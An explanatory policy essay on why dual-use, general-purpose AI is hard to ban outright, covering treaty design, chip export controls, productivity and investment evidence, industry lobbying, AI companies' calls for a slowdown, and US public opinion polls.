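# Why AI Is Hard to Ban Outright: Commercial Benefits, Military Restrictions and Treaty Design

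## What is the argument that dual-use AI cannot be banned outright?

A common argument against banning artificial intelligence (AI) outright is that it is too useful to too many people for a worldwide ban to succeed, so treaties should restrict particular weapons, uses or levels of capability. AI is software that does tasks people otherwise do by thinking, such as reading documents, recognising objects in pictures or writing computer code. Companies sell it to each other and to the public, and armed forces buy much of the same technology. The argument is often a reply to campaigners who have asked governments for treaties against some military uses of AI, and to researchers who want international limits on the most capable systems. Both sides tend to compare AI to nuclear energy, since governments restricted nuclear weapons but allowed nuclear power stations.

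### Dual use and general purpose

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. Governments routinely regulate dual-use goods by controlling who may receive them abroad, while civilian trade continues. In the European Union, for example, companies need official authorisation to export listed dual-use items, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's public database of legislation. The list includes nuclear materials, computers, telecommunications, sensors and lasers.

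The economics paper *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992), by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, gives general-purpose technologies three features: many sectors use them as an input, they have room to keep improving, and their improvement makes research in those sectors more productive. It names the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors as likely examples. A technology such as a laser rangefinder can be dual use without being general purpose. The argument against banning AI depends on both properties. Military AI is hard to separate from civilian AI because the technology is dual use, and a ban would harm many more people because it is also general purpose.

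Predictive maintenance, which is used in factories, is an example of dual-use AI. Sensors on a machine record heat, vibration and other signals, a statistical model learns which patterns come before a breakdown, and the owner replaces the part in time. Private firms often work this way, according to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022). In that report, auditors for the US Congress pressed the armed services to plan properly for doing the same with aircraft, ships and vehicles. The US Air Force uses such software on the engines of its T-38 trainers and C-130 transports, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* (2026), but officials said most of their AI maintenance projects were still experiments or market research. The method transfers easily enough from factories to military aircraft, but it is harder to get reliable answers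 from decades of old aircraft records.

In services, civilian and military AI overlap more closely because the product is nearly the same. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT...* that on 31 August 2026 the US Department of War announced versions of the chatbots ChatGPT and Grok for GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. The platform already had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million. In a press release, the Pentagon promised "a familiar commercial experience" inside a secure system. Most military work is unclassified paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting, and an insurer would want a chatbot for the same tasks. Other uses are more directly military. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*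 that national security agencies were using its Claude model for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, uses "general-purpose AI" to mean a system that can perform many kinds of task. This includes a chatbot but not a model that only predicts engine faults, although both belong to the same general-purpose technology.

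### Training, inference and compute

In training, developers run huge amounts of text, images or other data through an AI model until it has learned the patterns in them. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both take compute, the computing work that chips perform. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. Most computers have a central processor that handles many kinds of jobs, but AI developers rely on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once, and on other chips built to speed up AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) calls these chips AI accelerators.

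The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Using a trained model for one task takes far less compute. Copies of trained models also spread, as when Meta's LLaMA leaked onto the internet despite the company's efforts to limit access. For these reasons, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) concludes that limits on chips work best at the training stage. The division between training and use has since become less clear, because developers now get more of their improvement from extra compute at the time of use.

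### Five things a treaty can prohibit

"Ban AI" can mean quite different things, depending on what the treaty text forbids.

- A whole technology. Nobody may develop or have it, whatever they mean to do with it. This is an outright ban, and a worldwide halt to all AI development would be one.
- A weapon, as with anti-personnel land mines. States give up making and stockpiling them and keep access to the technology behind them.
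- A use. An international protocol forbids employing laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, and sets no limit on how powerful a laser may be.
- An input, meaning something a builder cannot do without. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and a treaty could restrict chips by agreement.
- A level of capability. Some Cold War treaties limited or banned whole classes of missile, nuclear-armed or not. A draft treaty against superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, which nobody has built) would set a ceiling of this kind for AI.

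A treaty can restrict something other than the capability that worries states. States worried about nuclear warheads limited missiles, because an observer can see a missile but cannot easily see what is in it. Lamberth and Scharre suggest the same approach for swarms of small armed drones. Prohibiting all of them, regardless of how intelligent they are, would remove the need to inspect their software.

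### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the case against an outright ban goes like this:

1. AI brings large civilian benefits.
2. Those who receive or expect these benefits will oppose prohibition.
3. Military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart, so a ban on military AI alone must either reach into civilian activity or go unchecked.
4. A global ban needs the states that gain most from AI.
5. So an outright ban is unlikely, and treaties should aim at something narrower.

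The argument that dual-use AI cannot be banned outright is mostly political. People who would lose from a ban will resist it, and some of them govern the countries whose signatures matter. An easy way around this resistance would be to prohibit AI in armies and leave hospitals, shops and laboratories alone. The claim that military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart is meant to rule out that option.

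Lamberth and Scharre write that banning all AI would be like 19th-century states declaring "No industrialization". In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), an earlier and longer version of their study, they ask whether a pledge to keep industry out of war would have covered civilian railways and merchant steamships, which could carry troops, or factories that could turn to making weapons. They expect many military applications of AI to be things like predictive maintenance and image processing, which are not weapons but still make an army more effective, so the line between military and civilian uses would be just as unclear now.

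This comparison applies only to a total ban on military AI, which Scharre and Lamberth call unworkable. They do not examine a ban on civilian AI. In the history they draw on, states did regulate products of the industrial age, including submarines, aircraft, poison gas and exploding bullets, and the leading powers met more than 15 times between 1868 and 1938 to discuss such limits. Several of the agreements collapsed, for reasons that had little to do with dual use. For example, the law required submarines to surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship, which left them vulnerable to even a lightly armed one. Scharre and Lamberth point out that these bans could have succeeded without any limit on civilian use. The difficulty of telling military from civilian AI is therefore a strong argument against banning all military AI, but a much weaker one against banning a specific weapon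 that states can define.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) rates the civilian and military sides of AI as "inseparable", but gives chemical, biological and nuclear technology "limited separability". These ratings are one author's judgement. Arms control scholars ask both how easily an observer can tell civilian from military forms of a technology and how widely both sectors use it, and the answers may differ between AI systems. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) gives an example of inseparability in which a model that scientists use to find new drugs generated 40,000 possible biochemical weapons in six hours. But the article also notes that existing controls on chemical warfare agents would limit or prevent production of such weapons. A treaty can therefore ban the weapons without banning the model that generated them.

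Lamberth and Scharre argue that each additional country makes an agreement harder to reach, and an agreement on a technology that has spread widely needs many countries. Cold War arms control was easier because two superpowers could settle most of it. The United States and China could similarly shape other countries' expectations about AI by going first. A deal between the two would be simpler to arrange, but both have reason to refuse it because they have about as much to gain from AI as anyone.

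Private companies make a ban harder still. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's point that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies are driving AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* adds that commercial and military competition sustain each other: if armies stopped competing, firms would continue for profit, and if firms agreed to slow down, military rivalry would push them on.

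The weakest step in the argument is the last, from "no outright ban" to "something narrower", because narrower rules do not always hold better. Lamberth and Scharre found that complete bans on a weapon have generally survived wartime better than rules permitting it in some circumstances, because violations are easy for everyone to recognize. A treaty may therefore work best if it covers a small target and bans it completely.

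Governments do not necessarily welcome even small restrictions. Amodei asked for two exceptions to military use of Claude, one for mass domestic surveillance and one for fully autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without further human action). He says the Department of War replied that it would contract only with companies that accept "any lawful use". This was a contract dispute, and a state might accept limits in a treaty with a rival that it would refuse from a supplier. Still, it gives reason to doubt that governments will readily accept bans on particular uses so long as they can keep the technology.

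### The nuclear model and its critics

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make a related argument in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), rejecting nuclear controls as a model for three reasons. First, AI has far more applications than nuclear fission, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Second, AI has no ingredient as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved advanced ones into China on a large scale. Third, a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might be an exception to this third point, because it could give its creator a lasting lead, though they call the concept "ambiguous and unproven". Anyone proposing a treaty on levels of capability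 has reason to challenge them on that exception.

They also propose an unusual alternative to a ban. They favour technical standards and rules for each sector, similar to those of the US Food and Drug Administration or the International Civil Aviation Organization, and they doubt that controls on chips can do more than buy time. Two years earlier, Lamberth and Scharre, who also thought an outright ban was out of reach, had called restricting large-scale compute "particularly attractive" because it would work even if some chips evaded the controls.

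In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023), of the London think tank Chatham House, described AI as "difficult, if not impossible, to contain". They argue that software, unlike nuclear material, leaves no traces that inspectors can measure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the opposite view and treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for binding AI rules with inspections. Yet both regimes leave civilian industry legal, so even their greatest admirers are not citing a precedent for banning a whole technology.

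### Unlikely, unworkable or undesirable

Writers on this subject slide between three claims that need different evidence.

People who call a ban unlikely are predicting that states will not agree to one. According to Quartz, Amodei made a version of this prediction in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, arguing that the prize is so large that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow down. Such predictions depend on what leaders want and fear, which a serious accident could change quickly.

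Lamberth and Scharre also give reasons why a ban might not work even if every state signed it. People disagree about what counts as AI, so "no AI" is a vaguer promise than "no gas". A government could also change its software after inspectors left. Engineers might solve part of the problem, for example by monitoring software continuously or fixing a system's functions in its hardware, but that would not persuade a reluctant government to sign.

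Whether a ban is undesirable is a separate question from whether it is feasible, and depends on what benefits it would give up and what harms it would prevent. AI Frontiers published the complaint that the nuclear analogy puts too much weight on weapons and too little on prosperity. The Ploughshares Monitor, which comes from the arms control side, also supports controls that spare legitimate uses. The five steps explain why a ban would meet resistance from people who benefit greatly from AI, but not whether that resistance is justified. Judging that would require weighing the benefits against the risks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence on the risks as slow to emerge and difficult to assess.

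## What is commercial AI worth, and to whom?

The argument against a ban begins with the claim that AI brings large civilian benefits, for which the evidence is uneven. A quarter of American businesses use AI and investors have put enormous sums into it, but most executives say it has not yet made their firms more productive. Much of the benefit a ban would take away is expected but not yet realized.

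### Who uses AI, and for what

In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% of US businesses with employees used AI for some part of their work, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to the Census Bureau figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026). Large firms use it more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six surveys up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with fewer than five.

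Comparisons over longer periods are unreliable because the bureau has changed its question twice. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", which left out uses such as bookkeeping and marketing. When it began asking about any business function, the measured rate jumped from 10% to 17.3% within two months, as Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, pointed out. In October 2026 it started calling AI "Super Intelligence" to comply with a presidential order. The question still covers ordinary chatbots and forecasting tools, so a "yes" does not mean that a firm has superintelligence in the usual sense.

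AI use is much more common in information and finance than in retail or manufacturing. In spring 2026, 39.7% of businesses in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with about 14% of retailers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate for manufacturers was 13.9% in February, according to *AI Adoption in U.S. Manufacturing Has Quadrupled* (2026), a trade press report on the same survey.

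These rates count firms, and most American firms are tiny, so a corner shop has the same weight as a bank. Counting workers gives much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from the end of 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, but 78% of the labour force worked at a firm that did, and 41% of workers used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) in their own jobs. Allen's figures imply that around 40% of manufacturing workers used generative AI at work, although only about 12% of manufacturers reported using AI. The count of workers is probably the better guide to who would notice a ban, though only 12% of workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week.

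The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives an even higher figure, reporting that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The figure appears to describe customers of Ramp, a business payments company, who are unlikely to be typical.

In the European Union, 20% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The rate was 42% in Denmark and 5.2% in Romania. A ban would therefore cost some countries much more than others, even within a single market.

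The OECD's *AI in manufacturing* concentrates on three uses of AI in factories, which are predictive maintenance, quality control and supply planning. In quality control, a camera photographs each finished part and a trained model looks for defects that a person might miss. Training the model is expensive but checking one more part costs very little, so a plant with high output has the most to gain. Banks use AI to look for fraudulent payments, software companies to write code, and many businesses to answer customers.

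Most business use is more mundane than this. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to the Census survey and found that firms with AI most often used it for sales and marketing (52%), business strategy (45%) and information technology (41%). Production, distribution and sourcing came last. Among firms whose employees used generative AI, 85% said it was for writing or editing. Even among EU manufacturers that used AI in 2024, slightly more used it for marketing and sales (27.1%) than for production (26.2%), according to Inzonex's *How EU manufacturers use AI*. The typical commercial use of AI is therefore office work, much like the unclassified paperwork the Pentagon bought its chatbots for.

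### What AI has done for productivity so far

Some of the best evidence of AI's commercial benefits comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied about 5,000 agents at a software company that was introducing an AI tool. The tool suggested replies to customers' typed messages. Because agents received it at different times, the study could compare those who had it with those still waiting. With the tool, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour. New and less skilled agents improved by around 30%, while the most experienced barely sped up and the quality of their work fell slightly.

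The study shows that AI can make people faster at a real job, and that beginners gain the most. But the study covers one occupation at one company, and its work, answering typed questions, suits a language model unusually well.

Factories had a harder time. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined Census surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 with almost a decade of performance data on tens of thousands of businesses. A one-standard-deviation increase on its index of AI use initially went with 1.33% lower total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour, equipment and materials used.

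Firms that adopt AI differ from those that do not, so McElheran and colleagues also looked at plants whose decision to adopt depended on having staff with AI skills. They estimated a loss of about 44% for this group. They warn against applying that number to digitally advanced firms, which would have adopted AI anyway.

The losses came from reorganising. Inventories of half-finished goods grew, plants bought more robots and shed workers, and older plants dropped management practices that had worked well. Over the following years, the surviving early adopters grew faster than other firms. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with roughly 2% higher growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. Economists call this pattern a J-curve because performance dips before it rises. The surveys predate ChatGPT, so the results mostly concern industrial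 AI and might not hold for chatbots, which an office can start using without reorganising production.

More recent evidence covers whole firms across the economy, and the effects are small. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average over the next three years.

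Two further studies compare firms that use more AI with firms that use less. Bonney and colleagues found that US firms using AI in more ways did better commercially, but in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), large companies with deeper adoption did not consistently earn more revenue per employee. Neither comparison can show what effect AI had, since successful firms have more money to experiment with AI and struggling firms have more reason to try it.

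AI can improve customer support by 15% without visibly affecting most firms. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, about 4% of a 40-hour week. If everyone at a firm used it that much, and the work done in those hours cost 15% less, the firm would save about 0.6% of its labour costs, which few managers would notice.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu made a similar calculation for the whole US economy in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of economic tasks that AI will affect over ten years by the average cost saving on those tasks:

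productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu calculated the share of tasks from one estimate that AI could help with 19.9% of work and another that using it would be profitable for 23% of that, which together give about 4.6%. He based the saving on experiments in which AI cut labour costs by about 27% on average. Labour makes up only a little over half of the cost of the tasks concerned, so the overall saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying the share by the saving gives 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% higher productivity after ten years. That is worth around $200 billion a year in an economy of about $30 trillion. Acemoglu lowered the figure to 0.53% to allow for tasks that are harder for AI to learn than those in the experiments.

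The formula is simple enough for anyone to substitute other numbers. Only the top row of the table is Acemoglu's, and the other rows are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Tasks AI could help with | Of these, profitable to do with AI | Average cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 19.9% | 50% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
| 19.9% | 100% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
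| 40% | 50% | 25% | 5.0% |

Acemoglu's inputs now look low. He took the 19.9% from a 2023 assessment of language models, the 23% from a study of computer vision, and the savings from experiments with early tools. Models have since become much more capable, which raises the number of tasks they can help with, and a given level of performance has become cheaper, which raises the share that is profitable. But limited adoption reduces the gains, at least for now. Three-quarters of American businesses still do not report using AI, and a task that AI could do profitably adds nothing until a firm uses AI for it.

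Other economists estimate much larger gains. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different evidence into the same formula in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), and their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, roughly what Acemoglu expects over a decade. In 2023 Goldman Sachs predicted that generative AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years. The executives' forecast of 1.4% in three years is about seven times Acemoglu's annual pace, but the two forecasts don't measure quite the same thing, and executives who have just bought AI may be biased in its favor.

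The formula also covers only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out new drugs and new kinds of products. It excludes most of the value people get from free chatbots too. But Acemoglu's 0.66% makes no deduction for accidents or misuse.

If Acemoglu is right, a government that banned AI because it thought it seriously dangerous would forgo gains about equal to the output lost in one mild recession. If Goldman Sachs is right, it would forgo several years of normal growth. The premise that AI brings large benefits is well supported only if future gains are much larger than those in the present data.

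### Revenue and investment

Investors are betting on large returns from AI. OpenAI reported annualised revenue above $20 billion at the end of 2025, and sales across the industry have grown steeply since then. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together made capital investments of around $400 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres and their chips. In early 2026, they planned to invest about $650 billion over the year. A sale of OpenAI shares in October 2025 valued the company at $500 billion, according to Allen.

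These sums are hard to reconcile with a gain of $200 billion a year for the US economy, even allowing for customers abroad. The companies evidently expect far more than Acemoglu does. They could be wrong, but the money would still shape their attitude to a ban.

Revenue is a poor measure of what AI is worth to society. A firm that pays $20 a month for a chatbot may get much more than $20 of value from it, or may be trying it out and getting nothing. Investment is a cost, and is evidence of benefits only if investors have judged those benefits well.

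### What a ban would take away

A ban could force people to stop using the AI they have, deprive them of later improvements, and lower the value of chips, data centres and shares. These losses would fall on different people, and a treaty could cause some without the others.

Withdrawing AI already in use would disrupt the firms, workers and consumers who use it, though for many firms the disruption would be modest. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to help with tasks that employees still did. An employee who drafts advertisements with a chatbot can still write them without one, though more slowly.

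Other firms would find it harder to go back. Among US businesses using AI, 16.1% had used it to replace existing software or equipment and 10.1% to replace a task done by an employee, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. They would have to buy the old systems again or find people to do the work. A factory that had reorganised its production around AI might go through a second costly adjustment to undo the first. Firms with no plans to use AI would lose little straight away. In the winter of 2025–26, 56.2% of US businesses told the Census Bureau they had no plans to use it within six months. Among manufacturers, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the most common barriers were cost and the lack of an applicable use.

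The customer-support study suggests that withdrawing AI tools would hurt inexperienced workers most, since the tool had helped them most. Consumers would lose a convenience that many of them get for free. In a Census survey from June 2025, over half of American adults said that someone in their household had used AI in the previous two months, most often to look for information, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026). Only 4.5% said they had used it instead of hiring a person. Most households could go back to a search engine. But modern search engines also depend on AI, so an outright ban would affect more than these users might expect.

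Treaties that keep existing AI in service would avoid the cost of withdrawing it but would still sacrifice some future improvement. The losers from that are harder to identify. They include patients who might have received a better drug, companies that do not exist yet, and anyone whose wages would have grown with the economy. Governments would lose tax revenue and whatever military advantage they expected. If a ban also stopped manufacturers from using the AI they had installed, those partway through the J-curve would have gone through the disruption without getting the growth.

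Freezing AI at its present level would still leave room for economic gains, because businesses have not finished adopting the models that exist. Goldschlag notes that electric motors took 45 years from their first use in a factory to reach 78% of capacity. AI is spreading faster than that, but most firms have yet to adopt it. If no company trained a better model after today, productivity could keep rising for years as firms worked out how to use existing ones. Estimates such as Acemoglu's are based on the abilities of early tools, so they are closer to the value of this continued adoption than to that of future breakthroughs. People who expect more from breakthroughs will think a freeze would forgo more, but they also have stronger reason to fear what such powerful systems might do.

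Asset values would fall first, and that loss would be the easiest to measure. Developers such as OpenAI could lose most of their value on the day a credible ban was announced. Nvidia and other chip makers would lose their best customers, and cloud companies would be left with unused data centre capacity. Some of the loss would reach ordinary savers through pension and index funds, since the largest technology companies are a large part of the US stock market. The buildings and power connections would keep some value for other kinds of computing. AI chips become outdated within a few years anyway, so a ban with a long notice period would waste less equipment than a sudden one.

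Adding the fall in share prices to companies' lost profits would count the same money twice, because share prices already reflect the profits that investors expect. Some of the loss to shareholders would also not be a loss to society, because some of those profits would have come at the expense of rival businesses. Sellers of older software, for example, would regain customers.

A ban would also benefit any workers whose jobs AI would otherwise take over, though little of this has happened so far. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that when the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected a 0.5% increase. Workers may therefore be less willing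 to support a ban than if they shared the executives' forecast.

States would bear these losses very unevenly. The United States has the leading developers, the biggest data centres and a stock market that depends heavily on both, so it is exposed to every kind of loss. A country that only buys AI would have few assets at risk, but its firms and public services would still have to stop using it. Countries with little adoption would lose little today by signing a ban, though some may be counting on AI to help them catch up.

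The companies with the most to lose know roughly how much they could lose, so they have good reason to lobby. But a small business that saves an hour a week with a chatbot is unlikely to find it worth writing to its government, even if millions of such businesses together gain more than the developers do.

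## Do companies and the public oppose a ban?

The argument against a ban is based on the assumption that people who benefit from AI will resist losing it. Companies and governments mostly have resisted, but the public has not, at least when it comes to the most advanced AI. Most Americans want development to slow down, and polls in the United States and Britain have found majorities in favour of holding back superintelligence.

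### Why a few large losers lobby hardest

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard account of who organises and who does not in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When lobbyists defeat a law, everyone it would have hurt benefits, including those who paid nothing towards the campaign. Each of them therefore has a reason to let others pay. A firm will pay for a campaign alone only if

own loss from the law × reduction in the chance that it passes > cost of the campaign

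Suppose, hypothetically, that a $20 million campaign would cut the chance of a ban by one percentage point. A chip maker that would lose $10 billion from the ban gains $100 million on average from the campaign, so it would pay for all of it. Now suppose that ten million small businesses would lose $2,000 each. Their total loss is twice the chip maker's, but the campaign is worth only $20 to each of them. They could fund it with $2 apiece, but each would do better still by letting the others pay.

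Olson thought large groups could get around this by making membership compulsory or by offering members something private in return, such as insurance. Most AI users belong to no such group, and neither do most people who would gain from a ban. A treaty that prevented a catastrophe would make everyone safer, whether or not they had campaigned for it. Olson's logic therefore predicts that industry will lobby much more than the public, whatever the merits of the case, so the amount of lobbying against a ban is weak evidence of how many people oppose one.

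### Election spending by AI companies and investors

In the 2026 US elections, AI money went largely through super PACs, campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. They spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The biggest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another main donor.

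Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave an associated nonprofit millions more on condition that none of it be spent on elections. Because some of the $79 million supported regulation, the total does not measure how much the industry spent against it.

The two networks fought hardest over one congressional primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. The race accounted for more than two-fifths of the $50.7 million the networks spent on primaries.

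After that they became much more cautious. Sledge analysed election records shortly before the vote and found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on one of these races was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans that either network supported in the closest races also lost. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

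AI donors can keep their influence even when they lose elections, because a legislator who expects an $8 million campaign against him may drop a bill before anyone spends the money. The donors borrowed their approach from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to reward friendly candidates and punish critics.

Neither network was fighting a ban, since none was under consideration. Leading the Future's donors spent heavily to avoid state safety laws that leave AI legal, so they would presumably spend more to stop a ban that threatened their companies. The industry could afford it, since four technology companies planned to invest more than 8,000 times as much in 2026 as the super PACs spent on congressional races.

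### The dispute over chip exports

Export controls are a better test of how companies respond when a government limits AI for security reasons. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration went much further with its AI diffusion rule, which would have capped how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle publicly opposed the rule, arguing that it would hand foreign markets to Chinese competitors. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, days before companies had to comply.

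Nvidia also fought to keep its sales in China. It had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit within the earlier export limits, but in April 2025 the Trump administration stopped it from selling that too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the controls were pushing Chinese customers towards Huawei. In July the government agreed to license the H20, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. Nvidia also opposed a bill that would have made chip makers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, and Congress left it out of that year's defence legislation.

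The government has since tightened a different part of the controls. Chinese AI companies had been able to rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing any. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips meant for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

Nvidia's successes fit Olson's logic well, since one company had billions of dollars at stake and a simple request. But the new rule suggests that the government will restrict a profitable trade when it thinks the restriction hurts a rival. Companies also disagreed about the controls. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and sells no chips, argued for stricter ones. An outright ban would give Anthropic and Nvidia a common reason to object.

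### The AI chiefs who asked to slow down

In January 2026 Amodei doubted that anyone in the AI race could be trusted to slow down, but on 12 September he published an essay urging the companies to slow down together. A few days earlier, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the heads of the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. They were Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the wider technology industry was more divided.

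These statements suggest that companies will not always oppose limits. A company can want to slow down and still refuse to go first, because its competitors would take its customers. In July 2026 senior staff at several of the companies signed a statement asking the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". A binding treaty would address that pressure by restricting all the companies at once.

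But the chiefs were asking for a slower pace, which would leave their existing products on sale, and endorsing one commits them to very little. A slowdown might even benefit the leading companies by making it harder for newcomers to catch up. Their statements suggest that AI companies might accept a limit on new models, but not that they would accept a ban on AI.

Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs argue that the public exchange of 12 September amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. Amodei had anticipated this difficulty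 in his essay, where he asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them.

According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself and do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements governed its safety. The suit is therefore weak evidence that consumers oppose a slowdown, even though it rests on what they would lose from slower AI. If the plaintiffs win, companies will find it riskier to restrain themselves by agreement, which would leave more of that restraint to laws and treaties.

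### What people tell pollsters

In two 2026 polls, nearly two-thirds of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In that poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while about a quarter said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% in February, with only 2% saying "too slowly". Another 16% chose "not sure", so the majority does not seem to depend on forcing undecided people to choose.

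Most people still favor caution when polls mention competition with China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in the September 2026 poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought the same of competing with China.

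CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on another September 2026 poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

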